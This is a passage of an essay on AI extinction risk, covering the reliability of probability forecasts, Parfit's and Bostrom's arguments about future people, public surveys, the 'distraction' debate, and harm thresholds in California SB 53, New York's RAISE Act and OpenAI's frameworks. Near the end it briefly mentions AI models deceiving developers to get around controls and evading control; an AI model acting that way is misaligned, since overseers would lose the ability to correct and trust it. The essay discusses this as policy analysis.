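In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in more detail the objection behind Vermeer's comparison of extinction forecasts to prophecies. A forecaster can find a probability by counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, or by calculating it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. Neither method works for extinction by AI, because there are no past cases and no such theory. That leaves personal judgment, and they argue that a number based on judgment alone is too unreliable to guide policy.

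A good record in other forecasts helps less than we might hope. Suppose three people each forecast 1,000 unrelated events that have a true probability of 0.1%, and one of the events happens. We can score them by their average squared error, with lower scores being better:

- Someone who always says 0.1% scores 0.000999.
- Someone who always says 0% scores 0.001000.
- Someone who always says 1% scores 0.001080.

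The three people's scores are nearly the same, although the first is exactly right, the second thinks the events are impossible, and the third is wrong by a factor of ten. Even a long record would barely show who is better at judging small risks. It would show that someone who always said 20% was much worse, because their score would be about 0.04. But human extinction can happen only once, so no forecaster can build up a record of predicting it.

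This weakens the sceptics' estimates as much as those of people who are worried. The superforecasters gave a figure of 0.38%, but nobody has shown that they can distinguish that probability from 0.1% or 3%.

Grace and colleagues accept that the people they surveyed are not expert forecasters, but reply that, however unreliable, "educated guesses are what we must all rely on". A government that does nothing about a danger is also guessing that the danger is too small to justify the effort. Stating a guess as a number at least lets other people argue with it.

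Some decisions don't require an accurate number. Suppose a safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk that AI causes extinction by 2100. With 8.3 billion people alive, this would save about three million lives on average by the superforecasters' median estimate and 25 million by the experts'. A cheap safeguard would be worth having either way. A very expensive one might be worthwhile only if the experts are right, so the objection matters for that decision, because nobody can show which group to believe.

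Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help whichever forecast is correct, such as better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. This approach works for dangers people already understand, but it is less useful for deciding whether to stop building more capable AI, because a pause would give up large benefits for little added safety if the risk is tiny. Researchers seem more willing to take a position on a pause than the doubts about their forecasts would suggest. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the respondents to a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Researchers could hold that view because they fear extinction, but they might also consider a good chance of a million deaths reason enough.

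## Why the line between extinction and lesser harm matters

A government trying to prevent a million deaths and one trying to prevent extinction might both slow down AI, but they would often spend their remaining money differently. How differently depends on how much worse it is to lose everyone than to lose nearly everyone. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes:

1. peace
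2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of people
3. a nuclear war that kills everyone

Parfit compared three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was "very much greater" than the difference between the first and second, though he expected most people to think the opposite. With today's population, the first war would kill about 8.2 billion people, and killing everyone would add only 83 million deaths.

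Parfit's reason was how long the future could be. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If all that time were a single day, civilisation so far would have taken a fraction of a second. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would regret the future happiness that extinction would prevent. Parfit added that people who place little value on the sum of happiness could agree with them, because the greatest achievements in science, art and justice probably lie ahead.

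The comparison depends on how likely the survivors are to recover. Suppose they have a probability *r* of rebuilding a civilisation with a full future, and would otherwise die out. The war that kills 99% of people then destroys a share 1 − *r* of the future on average, and killing the last 1% destroys the remaining *r*. Because the future is so much larger than the present, the second loss is greater only if *r* is above about one half. That might be the case after a nuclear war. But if an AI had killed 99% of people and was still running, the survivors' chances could be much worse, which would make the difference between 99% and 100% smaller.

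### Counting future people

Bostrom has estimated how many people extinction would prevent from living. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes his conservative figure of "at least 10^16 human lives of normal duration". A billion people at a time, each living for a century, would reach that total in a billion years. If the figure is right, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million saves 100 million lives on average.

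Suppose a government can remove either a 10% chance of an AI disaster that kills a billion people or a 1% chance of extinction, but not both. The table shows the expected loss of life from each, assuming that humanity recovers fully from the disaster.

| Future people who would otherwise live | 10% chance of a billion deaths | 1% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 100 million | 83 million |
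| 10 billion | 100 million | 183 million |
| 10^16 | 100 million | 100 trillion |

If only people now alive count, the government should remove the first danger. Counting future people reverses the order, and it doesn't take many of them. The two dangers are equally bad when the number of future people, *F*, satisfies:

0.01 × (8.3 billion + *F*) = 0.1 × 1 billion

This gives *F* = 1.7 billion, about 13 years of births at the present rate. Someone who counted each of Bostrom's future people as a millionth of a living person would still put extinction first.

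The assumption of full recovery matters more than the exact number of future people. A billion deaths is 12% of humanity. If the population stayed 12% smaller forever, a 10% chance of the disaster would reduce the expected number of future lives by 1.2%, compared with 1% for the other danger. If instead one in ten such disasters eventually led to extinction, the first danger would also carry a 1% chance of extinction. So even someone who cared only about extinction would have a reason to prevent lesser catastrophes.

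Matthew Rendall of the University of Nottingham cites an estimate by the American judge Richard Posner, who in 2004 "very conservatively" put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. That comes to less than $100,000 for each person then alive. American regulators typically value preventing one death at several million dollars, so the estimate is low even if future people don't count.

### Do people who will never exist matter?

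On some views, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who are never born don't miss anything. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) explains that some ethical theories treat extinction as bad only because of the suffering it would cause. The first row of the table applies to someone who counts only existing people. They still have a strong reason to worry about AI, since a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 83 million expected deaths, but they have no special reason to save the last 1% of humanity before any other 83 million people.

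This view is hard to accept in the case of an AI that causes extinction only by preventing people from having children. On the strictest version, this would be wrong only because it would disappoint people who wanted children and cause hardship for the last generation, which would have nobody younger to look after it. Many people would say that much more had been lost.

Parfit's own objection starts from the fact that big decisions change who is born. Imagine a country chooses a risky form of nuclear energy, and an accident kills many people centuries later. The policy also affected who met whom and when they had children, so the victims would never have existed under the safer one. If their lives were worth living, the risky policy wasn't worse for them, but choosing it still seems wrong. Parfit concluded that we need a principle that doesn't depend on what is good or bad for particular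 people.

Derek Parfit admitted that he hadn't found a satisfactory theory for comparing populations of different sizes. Adding up happiness leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a big enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. The case for counting future people is strong, but there is no agreed rule for how much to count them. This uncertainty makes little difference in the worked example unless future people's weight is close to zero, but it matters a lot to whether governments should put preventing extinction before everything else.

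A government could also count future people but discount them, as economists do with money. Parfit rejected this for deaths. He wrote that with a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. The correct figure is about 300 million, but that is hardly more acceptable. At a 5% rate, humanity's entire future would count for no more than 20 years like this one. Parfit did accept giving less weight to predictions that are less likely to come true, which is a different reason for caring less about the distant future.

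### How long the future is likely to be

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad challenges the argument from future generations. People who are very worried about extinction usually think the risk is high in every century until something changes. But if the risk stays high, humanity probably doesn't have a billion years ahead of it.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% per century and never changes. The expected number of further centuries that humanity survives is:

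0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4

Removing this century's risk completely, but leaving the later risks alone, would raise the total to 5 centuries. That gain of one century would be the same if the risk were 1% or 50%, because a higher risk gives people more to remove now but leaves a shorter future to save.

The usual reply is that this century is unusually dangerous and later ones will be much safer. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each century after it, eliminating this century's risk adds an average of 2,000 centuries to humanity's future. Thorstad doubts that there is good enough evidence for such a large fall in risk. Some people expect a friendly superintelligence to cause it, but that is another prediction about what AI will do and needs its own support.

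His argument makes the stakes of extinction much smaller, but extinction is still the worse danger in the worked example. At the present rate there are about 13 billion births a century, so four more centuries would bring about 52 billion people. A 1% chance of extinction would then mean about 600 million lives lost on average, six times as many as the other danger. On Bostrom's figure, it would mean a million times as many. A government could nearly ignore every danger except extinction if the ratio were a million, but with a ratio of six it would have to compare the probabilities and harms of different dangers quite carefully.

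### Futures worse than extinction

These calculations assume that the future would be good. If people were going to live in misery under a permanent tyranny, human or artificial, extinction might be better for them. Suppose there are only two possible futures, and the bad one is ten times as bad as the good one is good. Extinction is then a loss on average only if the probability of the bad one is below one in eleven. Nobody knows the real figures, and most people who make this argument still want to prevent extinction, but the argument affects which safeguards are worth having. A safeguard that made an AI keep people alive without making it protect their welfare would reduce the risk of extinction but could make the future worse.

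The argument from future generations also applies to disempowerment, which could destroy most of what Parfit and Bostrom hope for. Someone persuaded by their argument would care most about whether humanity can recover from a disaster, and extinction is the clearest case in which it can't.

### What the public thinks

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's claim about what most people think. They changed his 99% to 80%, to make recovery more believable, and his nuclear war to an unspecified catastrophe. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, 80% of people dying, and everyone dying. Those who put them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. The researchers describe anyone who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

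Some participants saw other versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody. In a third, participants were reminded to think about the long term and told that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe. In a fourth, they were told that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

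| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share of those giving the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad. Each participant saw one version.*

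Parfit correctly predicted the public's answer, even though the change to 80% should have made it easier to choose the second difference. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims and neglect the long term. The results for zebras and sterility fit this explanation, since both versions involve less immediate human suffering, although the effect of sterility in the American sample was just short of statistical significance.

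It is less clear that people would agree with Parfit if they thought about it longer. The reminder gave the main consideration for his view and none against it, yet only about half of the British participants chose the second difference. The wonderful future is also very different from the one people expect. In a separate study of 183 Americans by the same researchers, the average participant expected the future to be roughly as good as the present. Most people seem to accept that extinction would be a greater loss if the future were better, which is sensible whether or not they share Parfit's optimism.

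People can also see a considerable chance of extinction without wanting its prevention to be society's top priority. In Coleman and colleagues' surveys, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, was 5% among 185 Americans and 15% among 143 Chinese participants. The median chance at which they thought preventing extinction should become society's very highest priority was 30% for the Americans and 40% for the Chinese participants. Another American sample ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight issues, below healthcare and homelessness but above transport.

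These answers depend on how the question is asked. In the first American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority, although 71% said this would require a higher probability of extinction than they themselves estimated. Coleman and colleagues then asked half of 1,000 new participants to think first about a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the median probability they required for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no higher priority relative to education or healthcare. Most people apparently don't set priorities by multiplying deaths by probabilities, so a more accurate forecast might do little to change what they want governments to do.

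### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics think warnings about extinction do harm whatever the probability. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, described such warnings as science fiction presented as science and wanted attention on the problems AI causes today. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which helps technology companies attract investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the debate. The essay *Big bang, low bar* treats the editorial as an attempt to set aside a serious question.

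In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

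The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference fell just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment showed no such drop, and every group in it thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

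This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. It is much weaker evidence against Nature's version, which concerns governments, investors and access to the debate. Ministers and regulators have limited time and money, so they could neglect present harms even if the public cares about them as much as before. The participants also read only five headlines, while the critics worried about months of news coverage.

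Campaigners have a more practical reason to talk about harms other than extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced sustained public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. Several of them work for organisations that run campaigns or try to influence policy, so they know the problem well but aren't neutral about the answer. Even if these messages are more effective, the harms they describe may not be the largest danger.

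### Where laws and companies draw the line

Lawmakers have set their thresholds for harm far below extinction, so they haven't had to decide whether extinction is uniquely bad. The text of California's law on advanced AI is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's database of AI legislation, and New York's law is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with the law, while its *Preparedness Framework* sets the company's own policy on the most serious risks and uses different thresholds.

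| Law or policy | Deaths or injuries | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss, not counting falls in share value |
| OpenAI's legal compliance framework (May 2026) | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or loss |
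| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |

In each row, either the human or the financial harm is enough on its own. Fifty people is one in 166 million of those now alive. A California State Assembly committee analysed an earlier draft of SB 53 that set the figure at 100 people. Even OpenAI's "thousands" is well below the million deaths that MIT FutureTech's experts were forecasting.

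The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, defines systemic risk by a model's possible effects on things like public health, safety and fundamental rights, and doesn't set a number of deaths. The code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies follow the Act. OpenAI's compliance framework, which also serves as its public summary for the code, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

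A low threshold has advantages. Anything that could kill everyone could also kill 51 people, so a company looking honestly for the smaller danger should find many of the larger ones. Legislators who disagree about extinction can still vote for the same law. Courts can check whether 51 people died, but not whether a forecast of extinction is right. Both states also require companies to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as New York's starting date. One type of incident is reportable even if nobody is harmed, which is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

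The main drawback is that a single threshold treats very different dangers alike. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of causing 60 deaths and another has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. A company that considered only the chance of crossing the legal threshold would think the first model a hundred times more dangerous, but the first model's expected death toll is 6 and the second's is 8.3 million. OpenAI similarly says that the higher bar in its own policy is meant to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size. But that bar is thousands of deaths, which is still far short of extinction. OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* explicitly included existential risk in its definition of catastrophic risk, but the 2025 definition of severe harm doesn't mention it.

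The state laws also don't cover some of the ways a larger disaster could happen. Both exclude lawful activity by the federal government, which could include military uses of AI. They cover only "foreseeable and material" risks, so a company might argue that a danger nobody can describe in advance, such as the unknown methods Russell and Soares have in mind, doesn't qualify. A model evading its developer's control counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to the deaths, injuries or losses in the table.

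Those deaths, injuries or losses must also come from a single incident, and the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and his co-authors describe might never produce such an incident.
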